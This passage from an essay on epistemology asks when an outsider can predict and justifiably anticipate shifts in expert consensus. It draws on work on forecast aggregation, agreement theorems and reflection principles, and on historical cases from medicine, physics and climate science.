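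These findings are compatible, because each forecaster can overreact to her own signal while the group's average still moves too little. Suppose the forecasters all start at 10 and should close 0.4 of the gap to their signals, but instead close 0.6. If the signals average out to the true value of 20, the average forecast rises to 16 and still has 4 points to go. A forecaster whose signal was 35 moves up to 25 when she should have stopped at 20, and one whose signal was 5 moves down to 7 when she should have stopped at 8.

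An outsider should therefore treat a shift in consensus differently from a shift in one expert's opinion. A recent rise in the average of many forecasts may well continue, but when one forecaster has just raised her estimate sharply, a partial retreat may be the better bet. Early dissenters who point to a few prominent experts who have recently changed their minds are relying on individual shifts, not on a shift in the average.

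These tests may not prove that anyone could have predicted the errors at the time. The economists Leland Farmer, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson argue that rational forecasters who are still learning how the economy behaves in the long run can produce the same patterns. Professional forecasters follow the data closely, so it is hard to believe that they overlooked it, but they did not know the correct model of the economy in advance.

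Suppose someone tosses a coin with no idea of its bias, so she starts by putting the chance of heads at 50%. If four of the first five tosses are heads, her estimate should rise to 71%. After eight heads in ten it should be 75%, and after sixteen in twenty, 77%. She could just as easily have had a coin that favoured tails, and then her estimates would have gone down. Across all the coins she could have had, her revisions average zero, but an analyst who later looks at this one record may wrongly conclude that she was too slow to revise.

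Economists have only one history of interest rates to study, and it contains few long-run changes of direction, so it is weak evidence about whether such changes can be predicted. The same problem arises when someone sees that experts in a single field have moved the same way for ten years and concludes that the shift was predictable. Better evidence would be a set of predictions of such shifts, written down beforehand on many unrelated questions, that came true more often than the experts' own views implied.

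### When the evidence points beyond everyone's opinion

The forecasts so far have been of quantities. With probabilities, the right conclusion from everyone's combined evidence may even lie outside the range of their individual opinions.

The cryptographer Hal Finney gave this example. Jane and James each toss a coin in private, and both coins land heads. Each sees only their own coin, so each puts the probability that both are heads at 1/2. Their average credence is therefore 1/2. But James would have said 0 if he had seen tails, so when Jane hears his answer, she knows that both coins are heads. James reasons the same way, and both credences rise to 1.

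An eavesdropper who hears the two answers can predict this jump before either of them has had time to think. Jane could not have predicted it, because from her point of view James was equally likely to say 1/2, which would take her to 100%, or zero, which would take her to zero. She therefore expected no change on average.

The stated credences alone do not show how far Jane and James should move. If they had looked at the same coin, each would still have said 1/2, but they would have learned nothing from each other and should have stayed at 1/2.

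Salamon and Rayhawk, in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, give a less extreme case. Two people think there is a 20% chance that a coin is unfair, in which case it lands heads 75% of the time. One tosses it five times, gets five heads, and raises her credence that it is unfair to 65%. The other gets four heads and a tail, and raises his to 39%. The average of their credences is 52%, but the ten tosses together support a credence of 83%.

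Five heads are about 7.6 times as likely with the unfair coin as with a fair one, and four heads and a tail are about 2.5 times as likely. All ten tosses together are about 19 times as likely with the unfair coin. The starting odds were 1 to 4, so the final odds are about 19 to 4, a probability of 83%. The person at 39% had also seen evidence that the coin was unfair. He was below 50% only because he had started at 20%. Averaging the two credences treats his 39% as a reason for doubt, although his tosses should have made his friend more confident that the coin was unfair.

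Salamon and Rayhawk warn that the two sets of evidence must be independent. If both people had watched the same five tosses, multiplying the two figures would count those tosses twice.

### Making an average more extreme

Researchers who combine probability forecasts have a practical method for this, called extremizing: they take the average and push it towards 0 or 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

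t(p) = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where p is the average forecast and a sets the strength of the correction. With a = 1 nothing changes. With a = 2.5, an average of 60% becomes 73%, and an average of 80% becomes 97%. In a study of forecasts of international events, they found that values of a above 1 improved the accuracy of the average. This surprised them, and the paper is their attempt to explain it.

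Their first reason is arithmetic. If the right probability is 99%, a careless forecaster can be at most one percentage point too high but up to 99 points too low, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median should not have this problem, since about as many people err on one side as on the other. But extremizing improved the median too, so there had to be another reason.

The second reason is that sensible forecasters are cautious because they know they are missing information. Someone whose evidence points strongly towards an event may reasonably say 60% because she suspects that other people know things that would change her mind. But if every forecaster says 60% based on different evidence, somebody who knows this should be much more confident than 60%. For example, if they all started at 50% and their evidence is independent, two such forecasts justify 69% and ten justify 98%.

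A group's average opinion can be too moderate because forecasters make careless errors or because they hold different evidence. Only the second reason helps early dissenters. If forecasters hold different evidence, the average should move as they share it, and an outsider can expect that movement. Careless errors can keep the average too moderate indefinitely without giving the forecasters any reason to change their minds.

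Satopää (2014) took the success of such corrections as evidence that forecasters are interpreting different information. If they were all taking noisy readings of the same number, the best combined estimate would usually fall within the range of their answers, but an average often does better when it can go outside that range. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

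This limits how far the method applies to expert consensus. Baron and colleagues expect groups with more expertise to hold back less, and people who know they have all the available information should not hold back at all, so their average needs no correction of this kind. Specialists who read the same journals and attend the same conferences may be close to this, so a hundred of them who each give a claim a 60% probability might justify hardly more confidence in it than one would.

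Sometimes the average should be made less extreme instead. Baron and colleagues found cases where the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* introduces a method for choosing the direction case by case. On several public data sets, the method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases. This adjustment was needed more often when some forecasts were above the base rate, the usual frequency of such events, and others were below it.

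The same paper argues that forecasters should extremize away from the base rate rather than from 50%, which can reverse the direction of the adjustment. Suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. Two doctors run different tests on one of these patients, and each estimates a 30% chance of disease. Pushing the average away from 50%, with a = 2.5, would lower it to 11%. But both tests are evidence for the disease, since each raised the chance from 10% to 30%. If the tests are independent, the patient has a 62% chance of having it.

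An outsider who knows only that the experts average 30% can't tell whether to adjust that figure up or down. That depends on the base rate the experts started from. For a disease, the outsider may find it in hospital records. For an unprecedented event, there may be no agreed base rate, and two dissenters who assume different ones could adjust the same average in opposite directions.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the further concern that whoever extremizes a forecast is free to choose the factor. Researchers can fit the factor to hundreds of settled questions, but a dissenter with one unsettled question can choose whichever factor gives the answer he already favours.

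### Why a public prediction is harder to sustain

In all these examples, the outsider could predict a shift because the experts had not yet learned what he knew. What happens if he tells them?

Economists have studied this since 1976, when Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with a common prior must have equal estimates if those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. The result seems remote from real arguments, because people may need a long conversation to reach common knowledge and may learn new things along the way. Hanson's theorem about the direction of disagreement applies at any point in the conversation, even while people are still receiving new private information.

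Let X be Alice's present estimate of some quantity, Y Bob's later estimate of it, and Z Alice's expectation of Y. The proof considers all the situations compatible with what Alice and Bob both publicly know, weighted by their common prior.

1. Across these situations, Alice's estimates average out to the average of the quantity itself, because a rational person's estimates are neither too high nor too low overall.
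2. Bob's later estimates average out to the same figure, for the same reason.
3. Alice's expectations of Bob's later estimates have the same average as those estimates.
4. So the average of Z − X is zero.
5. Suppose it is public knowledge that Alice does not expect Bob to end up below her. Then Z − X is never negative in any of these situations. If numbers that are never negative average zero, all of them are zero, so Alice expects no disagreement in either direction.

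Alice can still make such a prediction privately. If the surveyor has failed the house and told only Alice, she may be at 10% while Bob is at 70%, and if she keeps quiet she can expect him to stay far above her. But once she tells him that he will be too optimistic, he learns that she knows something bad about the house. He should lower his estimate until she can no longer predict whether it will be above or below hers.

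Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, contrast this with what people do. In their example, John and Mary see a car speeding away. John says it is six years old, and Mary then says it is three. If they were rational and had a common prior, Mary's best public guess of John's next answer would be three. In practice, she can be fairly sure he will give a higher number, because he will defend his first impression. Cowen and Hanson report that people show the same persistence in laboratory experiments.

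Cowen and Hanson suggest that people start out believing they reason better than others, which means that they don't have a common prior. But people disapprove of this attitude when they see it in someone else. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that most disagreements are dishonest in the sense that people break the standards of reasoning they expect of others, usually without noticing.

Aaronson (2004), in *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, concluded that people who disagree must have some reason other than a lack of time to communicate, which would be a more charitable explanation. He found that if two rational people with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimates of a probability, they need at most about a thousand announcements to have a 90% chance of being within ten percentage points of each other, however much each of them knows.

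Wei Dai, in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, doubts that people could reach agreement by exchanging probability estimates. Each announcement helps only if the listener can work out exactly what evidence would have led the speaker to that number, and one mistake undermines every later inference. He also points out that rational people with a common prior may disagree until they have finished exchanging information. This is consistent with Hanson's theorem. Alice can be at 60% while Bob is at 40%, but she can't tell Bob that he will still be below 60% after he has heard her.

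The outsider with his thousand forecasters has the same difficulty. He has worked out that the true value is 20 and that their average will be 16.4 after the next revision. His forecast is good as long as he keeps it to himself, but if he publishes it with his calculation, forecasters who share his prior and trust his figures will go straight to 20, and the forecast will be wrong. A published prediction of slow movement can come true only if something stops the forecasters from using it.

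Early dissenters publicly predict that experts will take ten years to accept a conclusion that the dissenters say the evidence already supports. They may be mistaken, but if they are right, the experts' delay needs an explanation. Perhaps few experts have come across the prediction, or they have read it and doubt the dissenters' information. The experts may also start from different priors, or they may respond slowly to evidence for reasons one can study in the history of science.

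He should take the last possibility more seriously the longer informed experts remain unmoved. Suppose he is 90% confident that his reasoning is sound. He thinks experts who study it have an 80% chance of moving towards him within a year if it is sound, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If they have studied it and not moved after a year, his confidence should fall to 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9), or 67%. If he is still at 90%, he must have thought all along that the experts were less likely to respond to a good argument, and he should be able to say why.

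## When later expert opinion deserves more trust than present opinion

An outsider who can predict how expert opinion will change still needs a reason to adopt the predicted opinion now. According to the second version of premise 2, he should defer to later experts rather than today's because later experts will know more. Whether that is a good reason depends on what he expects to happen to the experts in the meantime.

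### What full deference requires

If an outsider completely trusts the experts of 2036 about a claim, his credence in it today should equal his expectation of theirs. This rule treats the experts as well calibrated. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, accepts that this idealizes real experts, but defends it because a layperson usually doesn't know in which direction the experts err, and can still expect to do better with their credence than with his own uninformed one. An early dissenter needs a stronger justification, because he could already defer to today's experts. He has to think that the later experts' credence will be better than that of today's experts, which is harder to show than that it will be better than his own guess.

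Complete trust is also rare. Elga (2007) points out in *Reflection and Disagreement* that he would believe his weather forecaster if she were confident of snow, but would conclude that she was crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. An outsider might adopt the 2036 experts' credence if it were 20%, but suspect that something had gone wrong with them if it were 99%. When he averages over the credences the experts might reach, he should replace such extreme ones with the credence he would adopt on learning that the experts had reached them.

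Trusting someone's judgement more than one's own doesn't require copying their numbers. *Deference Done Better* (2021) proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with their opinions rather than one's own. Suppose the experts are equally likely to end at 60% or 30% on A. The outsider knows from their record that they are too cautious: claims they put at 60% turn out true 80% of the time, and claims they put at 30% turn out true 20% of the time. Whatever the odds on A, he would do at least as well betting by their later opinion as by his present one. But his present credence should be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%, or 50%, while his expectation of their later credence is 45%.

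### Better information or better judgement

A nurse who has watched a patient all night and a consultant who has never met him can both deserve deference, the nurse for having more information and the consultant for being better at working out what such information means. The useful question for the consultant is therefore how likely pneumonia is *given* this temperature and this X-ray. The philosopher Ned Hall calls the nurse's kind of expert a database expert and the consultant's kind an analyst expert, a distinction he drew while writing about objective chance in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004).

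Elga uses the same distinction to repair the reflection principle. Suppose I trust my forecaster's judgement completely, and she puts the chance of rain at 5%, but I have been secretly seeding the clouds. I shouldn't adopt her 5%. I should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom I treat in this way a guru, and writes the rule as

P(H | the adviser has credences P′) = P′(H | X),

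where X is whatever I know and she doesn't. The rule also covers the person who will forget eating spaghetti, who should believe what their later self would believe if someone reminded them of the meal.

A profession keeps written records, so it loses less information than a person does, but it can still lose some. Suppose the technicians who knew that one laboratory's instruments were faulty retire without telling anyone about the fault, and the next generation trusts the old measurements. An outsider who remembers the fault should ask what the later experts would think if they knew about it.

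Later experts will usually have more information than present ones, but it is harder to know whether their judgement will be as good. If the experts of 2036 reason as today's do but have ten more years of data, anyone who trusts today's experts has good reason to trust the later ones too. Someone who expects opinion to shift because the field will adopt different standards of reasoning also needs a reason to think the new standards are better.

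Briggs gives the example of an agnostic who is thinking of taking a PhD at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief (roughly, they think that people may choose what to believe). He expects that if he goes, he will probably come to believe in God. This should make him more inclined to believe now if he thinks the university would teach him to notice a kind of evidence he has been missing, but not if he thinks it would ruin his standards. If he thinks it would do some of each, or isn't sure which, he should move part of the way towards belief.

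The prediction that he will become a believer is the same in all these cases, so it can't show which one he is in. A forecast that the next generation of experts will accept some claim has the same limitation.

### A change that nobody should adopt early

A passenger with a flying phobia would be foolish to adopt her in-flight estimate of the danger while still in the departure lounge. In a sense she will have more data in the air, because she will have heard the engines and felt the turbulence. But she would be just as frightened on a safe flight, so her fear isn't evidence that the plane is in danger. If an off-duty pilot in the next seat turns pale, she has more reason to worry, since pilots seldom do that when nothing is wrong. The strength of a foreseen reaction as evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

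Briggs states exactly when a person must obey reflection: she must be certain that she will update by conditionalization, and certain that what she takes to be evidence will be true. The phobic passenger fails the first condition. Almost everyone falls a little short of both, so Briggs also gives a rule for imperfect cases, called Distorted Reflection:

Cr(A | my later credence is r) = r − D.

Here D is how much the person expects r to exceed the credence her evidence will support by then. D is negative if she expects r to be too low. For the phobic passenger, D cancels nearly all of the increase.

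Briggs illustrates the rule with a magician, Persi, who will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he doesn't know, he will guess, and half of his guesses are wrong. So, supposing that you will end up certain of heads, your present credence in heads should be 95%, and D is 5 percentage points. The answer is the same if Persi talks faster when he is guessing and you know you will fail to notice. Expecting a small error every time has the same effect as expecting a large one occasionally, if the average error is the same.

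In most cases a person does well to trust her later self, who will have seen how things turned out. People also often know a fact for years without giving it enough weight, and the later self may have corrected this. A recruit may agree, if asked, that war is terrible and that he may see friends die, yet plan his life as though war were an adventure. After a month at the front he has learned little that he would have denied beforehand, but his judgement about what to do has probably improved.

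A person who trusts her later opinion enough to raise her estimate of a danger when she expects to become more worried must be equally willing to lower it when she expects to become calmer.

### From one person to a profession

The argument from better information carries over well to experts. They publish their results and can build on their predecessors' findings, so on most questions the experts of 2036 will have nearly all the information today's experts have, plus ten more years of work. They may also have seen at first hand something that today's experts have only read about. But direct experience can give people a stake in the answer as well as new knowledge. For example, the engineers who know a bridge best after it opens include some whose careers depend on its being safe.

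A profession's members change over time, and Roussos uses weather forecasts to show why this matters. If a forecaster says there is a 40% chance of rain and later says 30%, her listener should end at 30%, because her later opinion takes account of whatever led her to the earlier one. If a different forecaster says 30%, the listener should still take the first forecast into account. Roussos notes that a simple rule of deference treats these cases the same, so the listener always adopts the latest opinion. A field ten years from now is partly like the same expert with more information and partly like a different expert who speaks later. Its opinion should replace today's only to the extent that it is like the same expert.

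Elga's graded form of reflection suggests another limit. He thinks people should trust their past and future selves more when they agree with them on the issues surrounding the disputed one. A person's earlier and later selves share most of their other beliefs after an ordinary revision, but few after a religious conversion or a scientific revolution, and then each may reasonably distrust the other. So the more thoroughly a dissenter expects the experts to change their minds, the less his reasons for trusting today's experts are also reasons for trusting later ones.

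To test fairly whether later expert opinion is more accurate, one can look at past shifts on questions that something other than expert opinion has settled, such as the path of a storm or the result of a drug trial. If the test is instead whether a shift brought experts closer to what they believe today, later opinion will nearly always seem more accurate, because today's opinion is the latest. Elga discusses a similar mistake, in which someone looks at many red walls, notes each time that he saw the colour correctly, and concludes that his colour vision is reliable, though he has only compared his eyesight with itself. Many of the questions on which people dissent early will not soon be settled independently of expert opinion, so the dissenter has to argue by analogy from questions that do get settled.

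A dissenter also can't treat later experts' agreement with him as a sign of their good judgement. Elga makes this point about two people who judge a long series of horse races and often disagree. If one of them assumed each time that he was probably right, he would become confident that he was the better judge without having checked any results. A dissenter who trusts the experts of 2036 because he expects them to agree with him makes the same mistake, and he is also relying on agreement that hasn't happened yet.

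### A worked example

Suppose the experts' mean credence in a claim is 10%, and an outsider with no view of his own would normally adopt that figure. He thinks there is a 60% chance that the mean will be 20% in ten years, a 30% chance that it will still be 10%, and a 10% chance that it will have fallen to 2%.

| Later consensus | Probability | His credence in that case, with full deference | His credence in that case, if half the movement is evidence-driven |
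|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Expected value | | 15.2% | 12.6% |

If he defers fully, his credence today should be 0.6 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 2%, or 15.2%, rather than 20%, the most likely later figure.

With these numbers, full deference commits him to thinking that a rise to 20% is more likely if the claim is true (79%) than if it is false (57%). The first figure is 0.6 × 20% divided by 15.2%. If he thinks the rise is equally likely either way, perhaps because he based his forecast entirely on which research is in fashion, he is in the same position as the phobic passenger and should stay at 10%.

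Most forecasts fall between these extremes. Suppose he thinks that only half of any movement will be evidence-driven, meaning caused by new evidence or better reasoning. If the experts' credence rises by 10 points to 20%, his would rise by only 5, to 15%. If theirs falls by 8 points to 2%, his would fall by 4, to 6%. In Briggs's notation, D is half of the movement. His credence today should be 0.6 × 15% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 6%, or 12.6%. It is quicker to halve the expected movement of 5.2 points and add the result to 10%.

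As with Persi, he gets the same answer if he thinks there is a 50% chance that evidence will drive the whole movement and a 50% chance that it will drive none of it, provided that these chances are the same for rises and falls.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Today's 10% is the right starting point. If the outsider has good reason to think that the experts are already misreading their evidence, he should begin somewhere else.
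- The half that isn't evidence-driven carries no information about the claim. Pressure can also hold opinion back. If the experts' evidence in ten years will justify 30% but many of them will say less to protect their careers, a consensus of 20% will be too low and D will be negative.
- The same fraction applies to rises and falls. If a fall would be entirely evidence-driven and a rise only half so, the answer is 12.2%.
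- The forecast is sound. If he thinks there is an even chance that his method of forecasting is worthless, and in that case he would expect no net movement, his departure from the consensus halves again and his credence is 11.3%.

The "half" is also a judgement, because the forecast doesn't determine it. Someone who wants to stay near 20% will be tempted to choose a larger fraction. He can guard against this by choosing the fraction before working out the answer, and asking whether he would use the same one if he expected the consensus to move away from his view.

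### Using the same evidence twice

Suppose the outsider reads a new study that the experts haven't seen. He thinks its results are twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The experts' credence is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the study should take him to odds of 2 to 9, or 18%. He then predicts that the experts' credence will also rise to about 18% when they read the study. He takes this as further evidence for the claim and doubles the odds again, to 4 to 9, or 31%.

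But he has counted one study twice. He predicted that the experts' estimate would rise only because he had read the study, which he had already taken into account, so the prediction gives him no new evidence. He could reach 18% by weighing the study himself or by forecasting how the experts will respond to it, but he shouldn't add the two adjustments together.

To find out whether a forecast adds anything, he can set aside the evidence he has already used and ask whether he would still expect the experts to change their minds. He might, if he knows that several of them have unpublished results that point the same way. The forecast then gives him new information, and he should count it. If he would expect no change, the forecast adds nothing.

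He can make the same mistake years later. Suppose he defers fully to the later experts and goes to 15.2% today because he expects the consensus to rise. In ten years it rises from 10% to 20%. He may feel vindicated and add another ten points, reaching about 25%. But he had already allowed for a likely rise, so he should go only to 20%. If the consensus is still at 10%, he should return to 10%. If he would refuse to do that, he is no longer deferring to the later experts.

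### When only the fact of change is predictable

Sometimes an outsider has good reason to think that experts will abandon their present view but no idea what will replace it. The best-known argument for expecting this of science in general comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan. In 1981 he listed theories that were successful in their day but that scientists later rejected, including the humoral theory of medicine, the phlogiston theory of burning, and the theory that an ether carries light. He reckoned that for every successful past theory whose central terms we still think refer to something real, one could find half a dozen whose central terms we now think do not. Philosophers call the argument that our successful theories will probably turn out to be false, since most past ones did, the pessimistic induction.

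Briggs discusses a smaller version of the same problem. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and are justified in doing so. Briggs accepts that the scientist should already doubt the hypothesis if she expects her later evidence to be true and not misleading. But she can't infer from the failures of other small-town scientists which hypothesis is correct instead.

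The pessimistic induction has the same structure. Suppose the experts give the ruling theory 90%, a named rival 2%, and all other possibilities, including theories that nobody has thought of yet, 8%. After reading Laudan's list, an outsider lowers the ruling theory to 60%. If he divides the other 30 points among the alternatives in their existing proportions, the rival gets 6 and rises to 8%. The rival is then four times as likely as before, but still very probably false.

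Even this is generous to the rival. The theories that replaced those on Laudan's list were often unimagined while the old theory was accepted, so the unknown possibilities may deserve a larger share. If most scientific theories fail, that is also a reason to doubt the rival. The induction therefore supports lower confidence in the present view, but it doesn't support any particular alternative. A dissenter who argues that his theory is probably right because science has often been wrong still has to give evidence for it.

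An outsider should not lower his confidence in every scientific claim by the same amount. The philosopher Peter Vickers argues that some science is future-proof, meaning that scientists will still accept it whatever else they change their minds about. He identifies it by the scientific community's agreement rather than the theory's content. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to call the claim an established fact, and their community must be large, international and diverse. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer passes this test easily. The ether had many supporters, but the community of nineteenth-century physicists was much smaller and less diverse than the scientific community is today.

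Vickers also argues by induction from the past. His historical record is shorter than Laudan's, since communities of the kind he describes have existed for only a few generations, but his cases are more like present-day science. If he is right, an outsider should expect expert opinion to change very little, if at all, on claims that pass his test, and has little reason to dissent from them early. On questions where experts are still divided, the test is inconclusive, and the outsider has to look at what is likely to change their opinion.

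## What makes expert opinion move, with historical cases

Experts may change their minds because a large trial has reported its results, because their senior colleagues have retired, or because the government has told them to. An outsider might predict a ten-point rise in expert support for a view in each case, but only the trial gives him an obvious reason to adopt that view himself. Past shifts in medicine, physics, climate science and biology give some idea of which causes an outsider can detect in advance and which tend to bring experts closer to the truth.

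### Slow endorsement of published evidence

Streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, is the standard example of experts lagging behind the results in their own field. Researchers ran 33 trials of it on heart-attack patients between 1959 and 1988. Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, pooled the trials in the order they appeared and recalculated the result after each one. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the pooled odds of death were 26% lower with the drug, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 41%. The other 25 trials enrolled 34,542 patients and made the estimate more precise but hardly changed it.

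In a companion paper, *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials* (Antman, Lau and colleagues, 1992), the same group compared running totals of this kind with the advice in textbooks and review articles. The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* gives the delays they found. After pooled trials could have shown that clot-dissolving drugs worked, it took 13 years before more than half of the experts recommended them, even for specific groups of patients. For antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, the delay was 10 years, and a pooled analysis had been in print for six of those years. Antman and colleagues also found that some experts kept recommending treatments that did not reduce deaths or might even cause them.

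The history of streptokinase closely matches what early dissenters say happens. The trials were public, and an outsider who had pooled their results in 1975 could have predicted that cardiologists would come to favour the drug. He could also have explained why they did not yet favour it, since few people knew how to pool trials systematically. His forecast would have rested on the trials, so it would have given him no further reason to believe in the drug, but he would have been right years before textbooks recommended it.

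By 1990, seven small trials had found that magnesium greatly reduced deaths after a heart attack. *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) points out that streptokinase had needed twice as many trials and two decades to reach the same level of statistical significance. In 1993 an updated analysis concluded that magnesium was effective, safe, simple and inexpensive, and that doctors should start using it without delay. Then ISIS-4, a trial of about 58,000 patients, found no benefit, and by 1995 the doctors who had waited for a large trial looked sensible rather than slow.

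Even the streptokinase story is open to dispute. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of suggesting that it works. If researchers test again after each new batch of patients, the chance of at least one such result rises to about 19% after ten tests. Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, reanalysed the trials with a method that demands stronger results while the number of patients is small. By their figures, the evidence became conclusive only with the ISAM trial, which ended in 1985. Both of the very large trials that later persuaded doctors had started before ISAM's results were published. They also question pooling the early trials, some of which compared streptokinase with another drug, heparin, while others compared it with glucose or with nothing. If they are right, much of the 13-year delay was reasonable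 caution. They acknowledge that they work at the unit that devised their method and that they did not preregister the analysis.

In 1997 Jacques LeLorier and colleagues compared 19 pooled analyses of small trials with 12 later large trials of the same treatments. When the pooled analysis favoured a treatment, the large trial agreed 68% of the time. That rate is high enough to justify some early dissent, but anyone who saw a pooled result "significant at one in a thousand" and became 99.9% confident in the treatment would have been badly overconfident.

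### Anchoring on published values

Between 1935 and 1941, physicists using several methods agreed that light travels at about 299,775 kilometres per second. Today's figure is about 17 km/s higher. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, reviews the measurements on both sides of the change:

| Published | Method | Speed (km/s) | Difference from today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 | −18 |
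| 1937 | Modulated light | 299,771 ± 15 | −21 |
| 1940 | Modulated light | 299,771 ± 10 | −21 |
| 1941 | Modulated light | 299,776 ± 14 | −16 |
| 1947 | Resonating cylinder | 299,793 ± 9 | +1 |
| 1949 | Modulated light over several kilometres | 299,796 ± 2 | +4 |
| 1949 | Radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | 0 |

Raymond Birge, the physicist whose review had put the earlier value at 299,776 ± 4, tried in 1957 to explain what had gone wrong. A new instrument usually has many faults and gives a result far from the accepted value. The experimenter corrects faults until the result is close to that value, then stops looking for more. Each correction may be justified, but the remaining faults are mostly ones that push the result towards the accepted value.

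Birge noticed that eight measurements of the speed of light, from six investigators, agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated errors implied they should. Honest measurements with an error of ten units should scatter by about ten units, so suspiciously close agreement suggests that the experimenters influenced one another. An outsider in 1941 could therefore justifiably have been less sure of the official speed of light than physicists were. But he had no reason to prefer a higher figure, because close agreement doesn't show whether the shared figure is too high or too low.

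Wartime radar engineers did have a reason to doubt the official speed of light. Britain's Oboe system guided bombers by timing radio signals, and its engineers found that the official value produced systematic errors in distance. Most of these errors disappeared when they used 299,787.6 km/s instead. Like the physicists who changed the accepted value a few years later, they were relying on new evidence about light.

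A better-known story of anchoring concerns the charge of the electron, which Robert Millikan measured with falling oil drops. His final value, published in 1917, was about 0.6% too low. According to NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, the main cause was an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air, which came almost entirely from a student of his who had made a subtle experimental error. Richard Feynman later claimed that each measurement after Millikan's was a little higher than the last because physicists looked harder for mistakes when their results were far above his.

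The published values of the electron's charge don't show much of the creep Feynman described, which would have let an outsider extrapolate to the correct value early. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists them in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Millikan's figure was 1.592 and the modern one is 1.602. A measurement in 1928 gave 1.592, one in 1929 gave 1.599, and by 1931 a physicist using X-rays had reached 1.603. Most later values stayed close to that, with a few outliers above and below. Leaving out a review article, SciPython counts only two experiments by other methods that seem tied to Millikan's number, and the error margin of one includes the modern value. Opinion seems to have jumped when a better method arrived, and an outsider would have had to foresee the X-ray method.

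Physicists' excessive confidence is much better documented than the creep. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old measurements of physical constants with later values and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. Ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, and so missed it 2% of the time, missed it for 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets of measurements, the miss rate ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Someone who doubles an expert's margin of error will often improve on the expert without predicting a shift in any direction.

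### Caution in official assessments

Critics can also skew an estimate by attacking findings on one side harder than those on the other. The historian Paul Hirt found this in estimates of how much timber the United States could sustainably cut on public land. Logging companies, often in alliance with the US Forest Service, hired skilled experts to attack research that pointed to lower limits, and nobody attacked the optimistic research as hard. The accepted figures ended up more than twice what later work could justify, though the scientists may have believed their estimates were the best possible.

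Such a bias can arise even when everyone is honest. If ten studies estimate some quantity at 2 and ten equally good ones estimate it at 4, the fair average is 3. The average falls to 2.67 if critics persuade a committee to set aside half of the high studies but none of the low ones. Committee members who then try to be fair to both sides will still be working from a biased selection of studies.

Freudenburg and Muselli (2010), in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, argued that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarizes climate research, had understated the problem because industry-funded critics challenged alarming findings more than reassuring ones. If so, new research should tend to show that the problem was worse than the panel had said. To test this, they collected reports of new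 scientific findings from four large American newspapers that earlier researchers had found biased against the scientific consensus. The reports came from the two hottest and two coldest months of each year in 1998–2002 and 2008. Of 137 articles, 117 reported that climate change or its effects were worse than expected, 15 that they were about as expected, and 5 that they were less bad.

The ratio of 117 to 5 probably exaggerates the bias. Newspapers prefer surprising news, especially bad news, whatever their political coverage is like. Freudenburg and Muselli acknowledge that findings "roughly as expected" are unattractive to journals too. They also counted articles, so a study that raised an estimate by 1% had the same weight as one that doubled it. The researchers who coded the articles knew the hypothesis.

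In 2013 the historian of science Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues, including Naomi Oreskes, proposed a related cause within science. They argued that scientists err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and dispassion, and fear the embarrassment of a false alarm more than that of a late warning. They pointed to the panel's 2007 report, which left rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets out of its main projections of sea-level rise because nobody could model them well.

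An outsider who accepted either theory would have expected the panel's estimates to rise, and some outsiders did. The 2007 report projected 18 to 59 cm of sea-level rise by the end of the century, and the 2013 report, which included some rapid ice flow, projected 26 to 82 cm. The estimates rose largely because researchers had learned more about ice sheets. In 2021 the upper end was about a metre.

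Over a longer period, the panel's revisions were much less consistent. Its best estimate of sea-level rise by 2100 was about 65 cm in 1990 and about 50 cm in 1995. A prediction made in 1990 that the estimates would rise steadily would have looked wrong for more than fifteen years. In 2013 the panel also said that it had probably overstated the global increase in drought in 2007, and it lowered the bottom of the likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 2°C to 1.5°C. In 2021 it raised the bottom to 2.5°C and lowered the top from 4.5°C to 4°C.

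One-sided criticism therefore gives some reason to think that an official figure is too low, but much less reason to expect it to rise by any particular date, because the critics may not go away. An outsider also has to work out which side the pressure comes from. Climate contrarians say that scientists exaggerate to attract attention and funding, which would bias the estimates the other way. Freudenburg and Muselli answer that industry can afford to hire many more scientists than environmental groups can. An observer could at least check that claim, unlike a general feeling that experts are too timid.

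### Turnover of people

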